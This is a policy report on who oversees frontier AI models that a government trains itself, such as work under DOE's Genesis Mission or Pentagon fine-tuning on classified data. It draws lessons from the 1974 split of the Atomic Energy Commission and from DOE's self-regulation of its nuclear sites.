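# Governments Regulating Their Own Frontier AI Development: The Precedent of the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

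## Who oversees a government that trains its own frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train most of them, but governments buy them, help fund them and have begun planning to train their own. A government that trains a frontier model must judge whether a system it wants built is safe. The United States faced the same problem with nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the agency in 1974. The split gave commercial reactors a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but left most of the government's own nuclear sites outside its authority. The Department of Energy (DOE), which runs those sites today, still largely sets and enforces its own safety rules there.

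DOE could also come to train frontier AI. Companies or universities run most of its national laboratories under contract, on sites the government owns. Suppose one of these laboratories plans a training run large enough to trigger safety duties if a company did it. Whether the developer is a company or the government largely determines who, if anyone, must be told about the run beforehand and who, if anyone, can stop it.

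Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its output fits a large body of data. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. This measure is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, when nobody can yet test what the finished model does. A common threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which would take a computer performing 10^18 operations a second a little over three years. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover only developers who train above that threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

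Utah's HB 286, which used the same threshold and died in the state Senate in 2026, gives an idea of the duties involved. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and that whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. None of these duties would have let an official block a training run. New York and California have passed their own frontier-model laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Federal rules require less. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, but it does not require licenses or permits, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive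 AI law in December, when Keith (2026) wrote *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

The answers are different for the laboratory. DOE would know about the run because it funds the laboratory, and it could stop the run by withholding money or computer time. A company has no such superior. But DOE also wants the model, and nobody outside the department has an obvious right to be told about the run. Whether a state law can bind a federal laboratory is a separate legal question. The voluntary review in the June order takes place before release, and a laboratory may never release a model it keeps for its own scientists.

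Under self-regulation, the organisation that runs an activity also sets, checks and enforces its safety rules. Under external regulation, a separate body can set binding rules, inspect, and order the activity to stop. A test that the developer can decline is not external regulation, however competent the testers are. Self-regulation has merits, because the people who build a system usually know it best and fewer people need access to secrets. But when an agency's budget and standing depend on finishing a system, every delay that its own safety staff recommend hurts the agency, and the same leaders decide whether to put the schedule or the safety concern first. This conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it can do harm even when everyone acts in good faith.

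### Degrees of government involvement

A government is least involved in development when it buys access to a company's finished model. The company, as the developer, runs its own tests, and the buyer may run more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, also examines some models before release. It does so under voluntary agreements with major developers and looks mainly at cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the June order adds a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, which involves the director of the National Security Agency. That agency is part of the Defense Department (the Pentagon), which is itself a large buyer. In May 2026 the Pentagon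 signed agreements with seven companies to run their AI on classified networks, Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. In August it approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

A supplier can also refuse. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted the models available for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk. By September 2026 it had moved about 90 per cent of the classified work to other vendors, a senior official said in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Anthropic's refusal did not constrain the Pentagon for long, because other companies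 were willing to sell. But it came from outside the government, and a government that trains its own model has no supplier that can refuse.

A government that holds equity in an AI developer leaves development to the company but gains an interest in its value. According to Kalash's opinion piece *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. The formal checks on the company would stay the same, but its regulators would work for one of its owners. Kalash argues that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer and regulator at once without firewalls between those roles. He proposes holding any stake in a ring-fenced fund outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and capping or suspending the stake's voting rights.

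Supplying computing power gives the state more leverage because it can attach conditions to the use of the machines. A company or university still develops the model, but the agency that allocates the machines could demand safety tests in return, one of the bargains Kalash proposes. In India, the IndiaAI Mission supports domestic developers with public money and computing power, and Kalash cites reports that the government may take a small stake in one leading company, Sarvam AI, as a result. The government would then fund and partly own a firm whose models it may also have to regulate.

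The developer is harder to identify when a government takes a company's model and trains it further on classified data. The company made the original, but the government controls the data and where the new version runs. Company staff and outside evaluators without security clearance cannot examine that version, so the agency that ordered it does most of the checking.

Government-run training in the full sense means that the government directs the training and owns the model. An agency may hire a contractor to develop the model to its specification, and then check the result against a contract that the agency wrote itself. Or a government laboratory may train the model. The department responsible for the laboratory is then in effect the developer, and it checks its own work unless Congress has given someone else the authority to do so.

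If a government nationalised an AI developer, it would employ the company's staff and own its models and machines, so oversight of the developer would become an internal government matter. Kalash thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a related scenario, a "US National Project" in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and seeks unilateral control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. They think such a project could impose safeguards centrally, and they rate the risk of misuse as low. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high, the same as for lightly regulated private development. These ratings are their own judgement, but they illustrate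 a limit of central control, which is that the people running the race would still decide when the safeguards are good enough, even though safeguards would be easier to impose.

### The Genesis Mission

DOE's Genesis Mission mixes several of these forms. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which likens the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Secretary of Energy to establish and operate an "American Science and Security Platform", with supercomputers and secure cloud systems capable of large-scale model training, AI agents that automate research, and foundation models for particular scientific domains. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains once on broad data and others can then adapt to many tasks. The President's science adviser leads the mission overall,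 but the Secretary runs the platform.

The order requires the Secretary to apply classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity standards and to vet the people who use the platform. It contains no comparable requirements for the safety of the models. Each year the Secretary must report to the President, through the science adviser and the budget director, on the platform's status, its integration across the laboratories, its users, research results, partnerships, and any further authority or support the mission needs. The required topics do not include accidents or dangerous capabilities, and the order does not provide for outside safety review. It also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, a disclaimer common in executive orders.

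The programme does some of its own testing. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, spoke of a "red-team, blue-team element" in all its work. The teams simulate AI-driven attacks on their own systems and then improve the defences. This is sensible, but it tests whether an intruder could break in, not whether a model trained on the platform might itself give dangerous help or act against its instructions. Gil also described his role as being accountable for the mission's success, which puts the person responsible for promoting the programme above the people who test it.

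So far the awards look more like science funding than frontier training. On 8 October 2026 DOE announced 12 larger awards worth a total of $159 million, bringing the first year's portfolio to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One project, under the University of California San Diego, will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for biology. Another, under Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, will develop a shared AI system to design and run particle accelerators. Teams typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. If the same terms apply to models, the government would not own much of what these teams train, so that work would not count as government-run training.

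Companies supply much of the computing. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that eleven partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits by October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. This reverses the Indian arrangement, in which the state equips companies. DOE thus depends on some of the firms that any regulator of frontier AI would have to police.

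The order also includes national security sites among the mission's resources. DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons and does much of its work in secret. A classified model trained there would probably not appear in a public list of awards.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

The Pentagon has discussed adapting companies' models, which would spare it from building one from scratch. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises a March 2026 report in MIT Technology Review, which learned of the plan from a US defence official. Until then, AI models on classified networks had only processed secret documents that users supplied, without any change to the models' parameters. Training would change the parameters, so what a model learned from surveillance reports or battlefield assessments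 would become part of it.

The Pentagon would begin with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery, to see how well the models perform. A copy of a company's model would then be trained on classified data in a data centre accredited for secret work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the original report's warning of "unique security risks", since intelligence could become embedded in the models. For example, a model trained on a secret report might repeat parts of it to a user without clearance.

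Nearly all the safeguards in these accounts protect the data. They do not specify who would check how the adapted model behaves, and the company that knows the original best would see little of the new version. A compute threshold may not help either. Further training usually takes a small fraction of the operations used to train the original, so a threshold applied only to that training would not cover the adapted model.

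The reports describe a plan but do not establish that any such training has taken place. The Pentagon introduced ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government in 2026. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* describes them as custom variants of the commercial products and does not mention training on classified data.

### What US agencies have trained so far

In these accounts, which run to early December 2026, no US agency claims to have trained a frontier-scale model itself. The Pentagon's general-purpose models come from companies. Most of DOE's published projects are specific to one field of science, and FedScoop's review of the Genesis Mission's first year, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, mentions no DOE model at the frontier. The absence of public claims is weaker evidence about classified programmes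 than about open ones. DOE's plans could also change. In August 2026 it invited applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which is listed among the announcements on its page *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

The president has already instructed DOE to build machines for large-scale training, so the budget is the nearest thing to an outside veto. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, FedScoop reported in November, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work at roughly $467.8 million across three offices. Congress can deny a training run funding this way, but a yearly budget vote is a poor way to judge whether a particular run is safe. Industry contributions, which had reached $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar support by November, do not come out of that budget.

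## How the Atomic Energy Commission was split in 1974

### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the AEC through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and gave the civilian commission sole control of atomic energy, which at the time mostly meant nuclear weapons. Secrecy was paramount, according to *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025), a brief for a nonprofit that promotes advanced reactors. The AEC owned the laboratories and weapons plants, hired contractors to run many of them, and judged for itself whether they were safe.

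The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run nuclear reactors under an AEC licence. The AEC kept the weapons programme, but it now also had to help create a nuclear power industry and decide whether each proposed plant was safe enough to license. To promote the industry, it shared the cost of early reactors with utilities. Congress also passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which set rules on insurance and liability so that investors faced less risk from an accident.

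A strict safety rule could make a plant too expensive to build, and the AEC wanted companies to build plants. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997), a history of the years 1946 to 1962, describes an effort to regulate without inflexible rules that would impede the industry's growth. In a later volume, an NRC historian refers to the AEC's "statutory conflict of interest". Congress had written both duties, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, into the law, so the commissioners could not drop either.

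Even then, the government's own reactors received less scrutiny than commercial ones. Between 1957 and 1976 the Army built and ran eight reactors under a joint programme with the AEC, mainly to power remote bases. The operator of each one sent the AEC a hazard report, which AEC staff reviewed internally before approving the reactor without any public process. Ponangi and Lutz conclude that nobody formally regulated these reactors.

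### The Fermi 1 reactor

In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities, applied to build a reactor in Monroe County, Michigan. The plant, later named Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, a type of reactor that produces more plutonium than it consumes. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of experts that advised the AEC, reviewed the plan and warned in an internal report that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. An agency that wants a plant built can easily set aside a warning about missing evidence rather than a known danger, because further research might always remove the doubt.

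The AEC withheld the report from the Governor of Michigan and from its congressional overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Ponangi and Lutz write that the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking ceremony while the agency was still reviewing the application. The AEC eventually issued a "conditional" construction permit, which let the company start building and left the open safety questions for later.

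The Joint Committee asked its staff to propose reforms, and the staff considered three: holding a public hearing before the AEC decided on a construction permit, publishing the AEC's reactor safety reports, and separating regulation from promotion. Congress adopted the first two in 1957. The staff thought it was too early for separation because commercial nuclear power had barely begun, and the AEC reached the same conclusion in a 1961 study.

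This argument had some merit, since a separate regulator would have had few plants to regulate and would have competed with the AEC for a small number of experts. But delay meant that the AEC made its first decisions about a new technology when it had the most to lose from refusing approval. The agency could still overrule warnings after 1957, although it could no longer easily hide them.

Labour unions challenged the Fermi 1 permit in court, arguing that the AEC had to establish before construction began that the reactor would be safe. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision in 1961. The majority held that the AEC could leave its final safety finding until the company applied to operate the plant. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had invested millions in a reactor, the momentum would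 be on its side and not the public's. The plant opened, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though without a significant release of radioactivity.

### Internal reform and its critics

In 1961 the AEC tried to manage the conflict by moving its regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who ran the development and production programmes. The regulatory staff got their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners, so they no longer had to go through the people developing reactors. But both sides of the agency still answered to the same commissioners.

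The AEC's workload and the number of its critics both grew considerably in the late 1960s. In a 2014 post, the NRC's historian traces the controversy from radioactive fallout in the 1950s to power plant sites in the 1960s and 1970s. Around 1970, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the AEC's own Livermore laboratory, argued that the radiation doses allowed for the public could cause thousands of extra cancer deaths a year. The AEC disputed their estimate. Whether or not the estimate was right, outsiders had reason to doubt the AEC, because it was defending limits on an industry it was also trying to expand.

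In 1971 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the AEC in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC had told its licensing boards that they could ignore environmental issues that no party to a case had raised. The court held that the AEC had to weigh these issues itself, and the AEC had to rewrite its licensing rules.

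Public hearings began in 1972 on emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor's core with water if the normal coolant escapes. Without them, the fuel could melt. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics, challenged the evidence behind the AEC's standards for these systems. Under questioning, some of the AEC's own experts also expressed doubts. Despite the internal reform of 1961, these experts still worked for an agency with a stake in the outcome.

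By 1973 the AEC itself favoured a split. L. Manning Muntzing, its director of regulation, told Congress that there was "almost uniform agreement among those who have studied the problem" that nuclear power should eventually have a separate regulator. He said the time had come to create one.

### Energy policy and the timing of the split

The usual explanation of the split is the AEC's conflict of interest. In a timeline of its first 50 years, the NRC attributes its founding to widespread criticism of the AEC's dual mandate. *Atomic Fission* (2025), by NRC historian Thomas Wellock and DOE historian Eric Boyle, is the first detailed history of how Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act. In a Department of Energy article about the book, Boyle refers to the "various factors" behind the AEC's abolition, which suggests that the conflict of interest was only one of them.

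Energy policy was another reason for the split. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the Senate bill, gives a full account of the bill's origins. In 1971 President Nixon proposed a large Department of Natural Resources that would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research. The AEC would have kept its other functions, including both licensing and promotion. Critics had by then complained about that conflict of interest for more than a decade, and Nixon's plan did not resolve it.

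On 29 June 1973 Nixon instead proposed a new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which would absorb the AEC's research and weapons work and add programmes on coal, solar and other energy sources. A separate commission would take over nuclear licensing. The Senate Committee on Government Operations attributed the change to the growing importance of energy research and the wish to make the best use of the AEC's laboratories and staff.

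The Arab oil embargo began that October. In a televised address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to consider the energy agency separately from his more controversial plan for a natural resources department, so that the agency could be approved sooner. The aim was national self-sufficiency in energy, which the Senate committee hoped to reach as early as 1984. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0 in May 1974. In its summary, the committee put the consolidation of energy research first and described the separation of regulation from promotion as an "additional purpose".

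The energy crisis doesn't fully explain the split. Nixon proposed the separate regulator several months before the embargo, and he could have moved the licensing staff into ERDA with everyone else. But ERDA's main mission was to develop energy technology, and after years of criticism almost nobody defended housing regulators in such an agency. The conflict of interest explains why the regulators got their own agency, while energy policy better explains why Congress broke up the AEC in 1974. According to the NRC's historian, both the nuclear industry and its opponents welcomed the new regulator, although for different reasons.

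### What each agency received

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The NRC took over the AEC's licensing and related regulatory work. ERDA took nearly everything else, including the national laboratories and the weapons complex, and became part of the new DOE on 1 October 1977.

About 1,970 AEC employees went to the NRC and 6,320 to ERDA. These figures leave out contractors, so they understate how much of the AEC stayed with ERDA, the developer. The Senate Committee on Government Operations counted about 85,000 contractor employees in the AEC's laboratories, weapons plants and other installations, who would move to ERDA with those facilities. By the committee's figures, former AEC programmes made up $3.78 billion, or about 90 per cent, of ERDA's planned $4.19 billion budget. Military development and production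 accounted for $1.54 billion, slightly more than the civilian energy work from the AEC.

The committee made the new regulator more independent than the administration had proposed. Under the original bill, the sitting AEC commissioners would have become the first members of the new commission without Senate confirmation, and a single director would again have supervised all regulatory work. The committee required the Senate to confirm every member and divided the work among three directors, each with direct access to the commission. It also gave the regulator its own research office. The administration had planned for the regulator to rely on ERDA for safety research, which would have made it depend on the developer for evidence about the developer's own technology. The enacted law included the research office and provided for five commissioners, with limits on how many could belong to one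 party.

The senators also worried that former AEC staff would favour nuclear power over other energy sources inside ERDA, a concern environmental and citizen groups had raised at the hearings. The committee therefore required ERDA's top two officials to be energy generalists, set up separate divisions for solar energy and conservation, and guaranteed each civilian division a minimum share of the research budget unless Congress enacted a separate policy. These measures show that the committee understood that an agency's staff and budget can bias its decisions. But they dealt with competition between energy sources, and the committee handled the safety of ERDA's own nuclear sites quite differently.

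### Section 202 and the government's own sites

The Atomic Energy Act requires any "person" to hold a licence for activities involving a reactor. Its definition of a person excludes DOE and its contractors, as Ponangi and Lutz explain, and section 110a of the Act contains further exclusions. Without some exception, then, the NRC would have had no licensing power over any ERDA facility. Section 202 of the 1974 Act created the exception. The U.S. Code's *Licensing and related regulatory functions respecting selected Administration facilities* gives the NRC licensing authority over a short list of ERDA facilities "notwithstanding" the exclusions. The original list had four entries:

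- Demonstration reactors of the liquid metal fast breeder type, when they supply power to an electric utility or otherwise serve to show that the design is suitable for commercial use.
- Other demonstration reactors that serve the same purposes, except those that already existed when the Act took effect.
- Facilities that mainly receive and store high-level radioactive waste from commercially licensed activities. High-level waste is the intensely radioactive material left over from nuclear fuel.
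- Facilities "authorized for the express purpose" of long-term storage of ERDA's own high-level waste, unless they are part of research and development.

The list affected ERDA's most expensive civilian nuclear project, the liquid metal fast breeder, which accounted for $473 million of the $724 million requested for civilian fission research in fiscal year 1975. The administration's bill covered only future demonstration reactors that were part of a utility's system and future facilities for commercial waste. The Senate Committee on Government Operations added demonstration reactors outside a utility's system and long-term storage of the government's own waste.

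Most of these facilities had some connection to commercial nuclear power. Senators wanted the NRC to gain "early expertise in new generations of nuclear technology as they approach commercial application", according to the Senate report quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979). This would prepare the NRC to regulate breeder reactors if utilities bought them. The same reason did not apply to reactors that made plutonium for bombs, because utilities would never buy those.

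The committee had also defined the conflict of interest narrowly, as one between regulating the nuclear power industry and developing technology for it. Moving licensing to the NRC largely resolved that conflict. But the AEC had also been running weapons plants and judging their safety, and ERDA inherited both roles. A national laboratory that trained a frontier AI model for the government's own use would be more like these weapons plants than like a demonstration reactor.

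The Senate committee acknowledged that most of the waste then leaking from the AEC's temporary tanks came from the weapons programmes. It nevertheless stated that it did not intend to require licences for existing storage facilities, or for short-term storage connected with ERDA's research. The committee expected that commercial reactors would eventually produce more high-level waste than government ones, probably in the 1980s, and it wanted new storage sites to meet strict standards from the start. As a result, the strictest oversight applied to facilities that ERDA had not yet built, while ERDA kept control of the tanks known to be leaking.

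For the sites outside the list, the committee relied on ERDA's own Assistant Administrator for Environment and Safety, who was to inspect and audit the whole agency, including test reactors, waste storage and the protection of weapons material from theft. The committee called this function "especially imperative" where the NRC would have no licensing power. The post had some standing because the President appointed the official and the Senate confirmed the appointment. But the official evaluated safety and made recommendations to the head of ERDA, who was also responsible for producing weapons and developing reactors. This was self-regulation, much like the AEC's internal reform of 1961, and DOE later built its own system of safety rules and enforcement on the same basis.

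A dispute over waste tanks soon tested the limits of section 202. Congress gave ERDA money in the 1976 and 1977 budgets to build 22 tanks for high-level waste from weapons production, at Hanford in Washington State and Savannah River in South Carolina. *Site-specific EIS ordered but injunctive relief denied in nuclear waste storage case*, a law journal article, notes that the new tanks were to replace older, leaking ones. In August 1975 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked ERDA to obtain an NRC permit and the NRC to assert its authority. ERDA replied that it needed no licence because the tanks were for short-term storage. The NRC also concluded it had no jurisdiction.

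ERDA told Congress that it would use the tanks for short-term storage until long-term facilities became available, which it expected to take 15 to 20 years after construction. The environmental group argued that the law should be applied according to how long the waste was likely to stay in the tanks. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 1979. It held that the test under Section 202 was the purpose for which Congress or ERDA had authorised the tanks, and that neither had authorised them for long-term storage.

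This was a reasonable reading of the text, and Congress itself had accepted ERDA's description of the 1976 tanks. But it meant that the developer's description of a project could affect whether the project had an outside regulator. The same problem could arise with any rule that depends on a developer's stated purpose, such as one that covers AI models intended for public release but exempts those described as research.

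The environmental group did better under the National Environmental Policy Act. The court found that ERDA should have prepared an environmental statement that considered safer designs for the tanks. ERDA's broad studies of waste management at the two sites were not enough because they did not discuss the design of individual tanks. The court required the analysis but did not stop construction. An agency preparing an environmental statement must set out alternatives in public, but it still chooses among them.

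Congress was aware of the gap by November 1978, when it ordered the NRC to study with DOE whether to extend NRC authority to federal waste storage and disposal that it did not already cover. The report was due by March 1979 and had to include a full inventory of such activities. According to the U.S. Code, Congress has amended section 202 only once since 1974. In 1998 it added plants that make fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides for commercial reactors under contract to DOE. The addition followed the commercial logic of the original list and left existing weapons sites outside the NRC's licensing authority.

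## How the Department of Energy approves and polices its own nuclear sites

Section 202 gave the NRC authority over only a few kinds of government nuclear facility, and DOE approves and inspects nearly all the others itself. In 1998 there were about 3,500 of them, at 34 sites in 13 states, according to *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Weapons and cleanup programmes paid for about 80 per cent of them.

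### Why DOE and its contractors need no licence

Section 11s of the Atomic Energy Act broadly defines the "person" who needs a licence to include companies, universities, states, foreign governments and any "Government agency other than the Commission" (U.S. Code, *Definitions*). The Commission was the AEC, which licensed others and had no need to license itself. *Beyond the NRC* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that the same exception now covers DOE.

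Other federal agencies are persons under this definition, so a facility is not exempt just because it belongs to the government. Ponangi and Lutz note that the NRC licenses a research reactor at the Pentagon's Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute. In 1998, GAO found that DOE was the only federal agency whose facilities were essentially exempt from NRC regulation.

A company or university that runs a laboratory for DOE is legally a "person". Section 110a, in the U.S. Code's *Regulations implementing requirements relating to licensing for components*, extends the exemption to such contractors. Nobody needs a licence to build or operate a facility "under contract with and for the account of" the Commission, which now means DOE. The exemption covers only work done for DOE, so the same company would need a licence to build a reactor for a utility.

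Orrick concludes that who regulates a project depends more on its mission than on its technology. DOE's experimental reactor EBR-II, for example, produced electricity without an NRC licence because the power was incidental to research. The NRC licenses 29 research and test reactors, many of them at universities or hospitals, yet DOE's Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho and High Flux Isotope Reactor in Tennessee have never gone through NRC licensing.

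### How one facility gets approval

DOE's main safety rule for its nuclear sites is Part 830 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which it revised in *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020). The strictest requirements apply to facilities in three hazard categories, which depend on how much radioactive material a facility holds and how much harm it could do. The amount of material serves as a threshold, much as FLOP does in AI laws. Part 830 covers only nuclear facilities, so training an AI model would not require a laboratory to take any of the steps below.

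The Low-Activity Waste Facility at Hanford, the former plutonium complex in Washington State, turns the less radioactive part of the site's tank waste into glass. Bechtel National, a private company, built the plant for DOE and has been starting it up.

Under Part 830, the contractor writes the safety analysis for its own facility. For a new facility, it first prepares a preliminary analysis, which DOE must approve before the contractor buys materials or starts building. DOE can allow limited work earlier if it finds that the work will not harm public health and safety and is "in the best interests of DOE". An external regulator would have no reason to consider whether early construction suited the developer.

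The contractor then writes a full documented safety analysis. It describes the facility and the work, identifies natural and man-made hazards, evaluates possible accidents, and sets out the controls that would protect workers, the public and the environment. The contractor uses this analysis to derive technical safety requirements, which are limits that operators must observe. At Hanford this was the job of Bechtel, which pays the engineers who do such work and recovers the cost from DOE under its contract.

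Contractors have considerable discretion when they write a safety analysis. In 2025 another Hanford contractor, H2C, was revising the analysis for the waste tanks. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is an independent body that advises DOE but cannot give it orders. Its inspectors at the site reported that H2C's method could leave some accidents with severe consequences without a safety control if H2C judged their likelihood to be below 1 in 10,000, though H2C planned to justify these decisions in the analysis (DNFSB 2025). Engineers often set aside very unlikely accidents, and an outside regulator might accept the same reasoning. But H2C's estimates were qualitative judgements, and a low estimate could spare H2C from having to install and maintain a control.

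The contractor cannot begin operating a new facility until the Department of Energy (DOE) issues a safety evaluation report approving the analysis. At Hanford, the decision fell to DOE's Office of River Protection, whose federal staff DOE pays. DOE announced the approval when it still expected the plant to start as soon as 2022. According to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 29 No. 22*, the office signed off after an independent review. Its manager, Brian Vance, called the approval a benchmark for safety oversight and the start of the transition to an operating plant, both of which were his office's responsibility.

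The Department of Energy (DOE) limits its reviewers' discretion with written criteria. Its standard *DOE-STD-1104-2016* (2016) explains how to assess an analysis and sets a minimum rank for the official who approves it. The criteria refer to a guideline of 25 rem for the radiation dose an accident could give people off site, roughly 40 times the average American's yearly dose.

Under these criteria, the people who run the programme still make the decision. The Department of Energy's *Enterprise Assessments Review of the Delegation of Safety Basis Approval Authority* (2016) examined how officials delegate approval authority within the offices for science, nuclear energy and environmental cleanup, and within NNSA. Each of these offices also has research, production or cleanup to complete. Part 830 requires a contractor's independent assessors to have "freedom from line management" (the managers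 responsible for getting the work done), but DOE's approving officials are part of line management.

A separate DOE office, Enterprise Assessments, checks some of these decisions. Its *Safety Basis Assessment at the Hanford Site Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2020) examined a revised version of the facility's analysis and DOE's evaluation report. Enterprise Assessments reports to the Secretary of Energy rather than to the cleanup programme, so its staff can criticise a project without criticising their own managers' work. But it does not decide whether a facility may operate, and the Secretary is also responsible for the cleanup. The AEC's regulatory staff were in much the same position after the 1961 reform.

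**Readiness.** Equipment or staff may not be ready even when the approved analysis is sound. Bechtel therefore tested the plant first with a harmless substitute for tank waste. *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending December 6, 2024*, by the DNFSB's inspectors at the site (Caleca, Fox and Meyer, 2024), describes how this stage began. Bechtel resolved the problems that a review had identified as needing to be fixed before starting, submitted a plan for those that could wait, and declared itself ready. The official designated to decide, called the "startup authorization authority", then let Bechtel bring in ammonia and begin testing.

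More reviews followed before the plant could take radioactive waste. Hanford Vit Plant's *Journey to Commissioning* describes an external assessment, completed in April 2025, of whether staff had put the safety analysis fully into practice. A rehearsal for the contractor's formal readiness review came next. DOE requires these steps and gives the final approval. Reviewers from outside a project can catch mistakes that its own staff overlook, but they may still work for DOE or another of its contractors.

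The plant has since begun to treat waste. Dailyfly's *Washington State Officials say Hanford Nuclear Waste now Being Turned into Glass* reports that Washington's ecology department issued an operating permit and its health department approved eight licences for radioactive air emissions. These state officials worked for neither DOE nor Bechtel. Their authority came from environmental law, which mainly concerns waste and emissions, and their approvals do not replace a nuclear safety licence.

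Once a facility is running, the contractor checks whether each new test or change to equipment or procedures raises an "unreviewed safety question". It does if it could make a known type of accident more likely or more severe, or create a new type, or if the existing analysis may be inadequate. The contractor then needs DOE's approval before going ahead. If the contractor's staff find no such question, the work can proceed without separate approval, and the contractor sends DOE a summary of these findings once a year.

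This screening became more important in 2020, when DOE stopped requiring its own approval of each facility's annual safety update. Some members of the public objected that many small changes could add up to a larger risk. DOE agreed that the screening now mattered more, but argued that it should approve significant changes once, when contractors propose them, rather than again each year. It also pointed out that it can order changes to a safety analysis at any time. Both points are reasonable, but DOE now depends more on contractors to recognise which changes are significant.

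The same revision dropped a test of whether a change reduced a facility's "margin of safety". DOE considered the test vague and of no safety benefit. Public comments led DOE to withdraw one proposal, which would have let it change the method for assigning hazard categories without consulting the public again.

### How an NRC licence differs

Ponangi and Lutz explain that the 1974 Act frees the NRC's commissioners from the supervision or direction of any other government officer or agency. The commissioners therefore do not answer to an agency that wants the plant built. Fees from licensees cover most of the NRC's costs, but a utility cannot set an NRC reviewer's salary or promote the reviewer for keeping a project on schedule.

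The public can also take part in the NRC's decisions. According to the NRC (2026), Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on a construction permit for a commercial reactor even if nobody contests the permit. The agency was then revising these hearings in response to an order to streamline them. Opponents can also seek a contested hearing. DOE's Part 830 provides no hearing at which neighbours or outside experts could challenge a facility's safety analysis. DOE took public comments on the rule, but its officials can apply it to a particular plant without inviting any.

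The NRC publishes its safety evaluations, environmental statements and decisions, which gives outsiders the evidence they need to challenge a licence. DOE announces approvals and publishes some of its internal assessments, but Part 830 does not require it to publish the contractor's analysis or the report approving that analysis. Secrecy is sometimes necessary, since a detailed account of a weapons plant's weak points could help an attacker. But it may also leave outsiders unable to judge whether a review was thorough.

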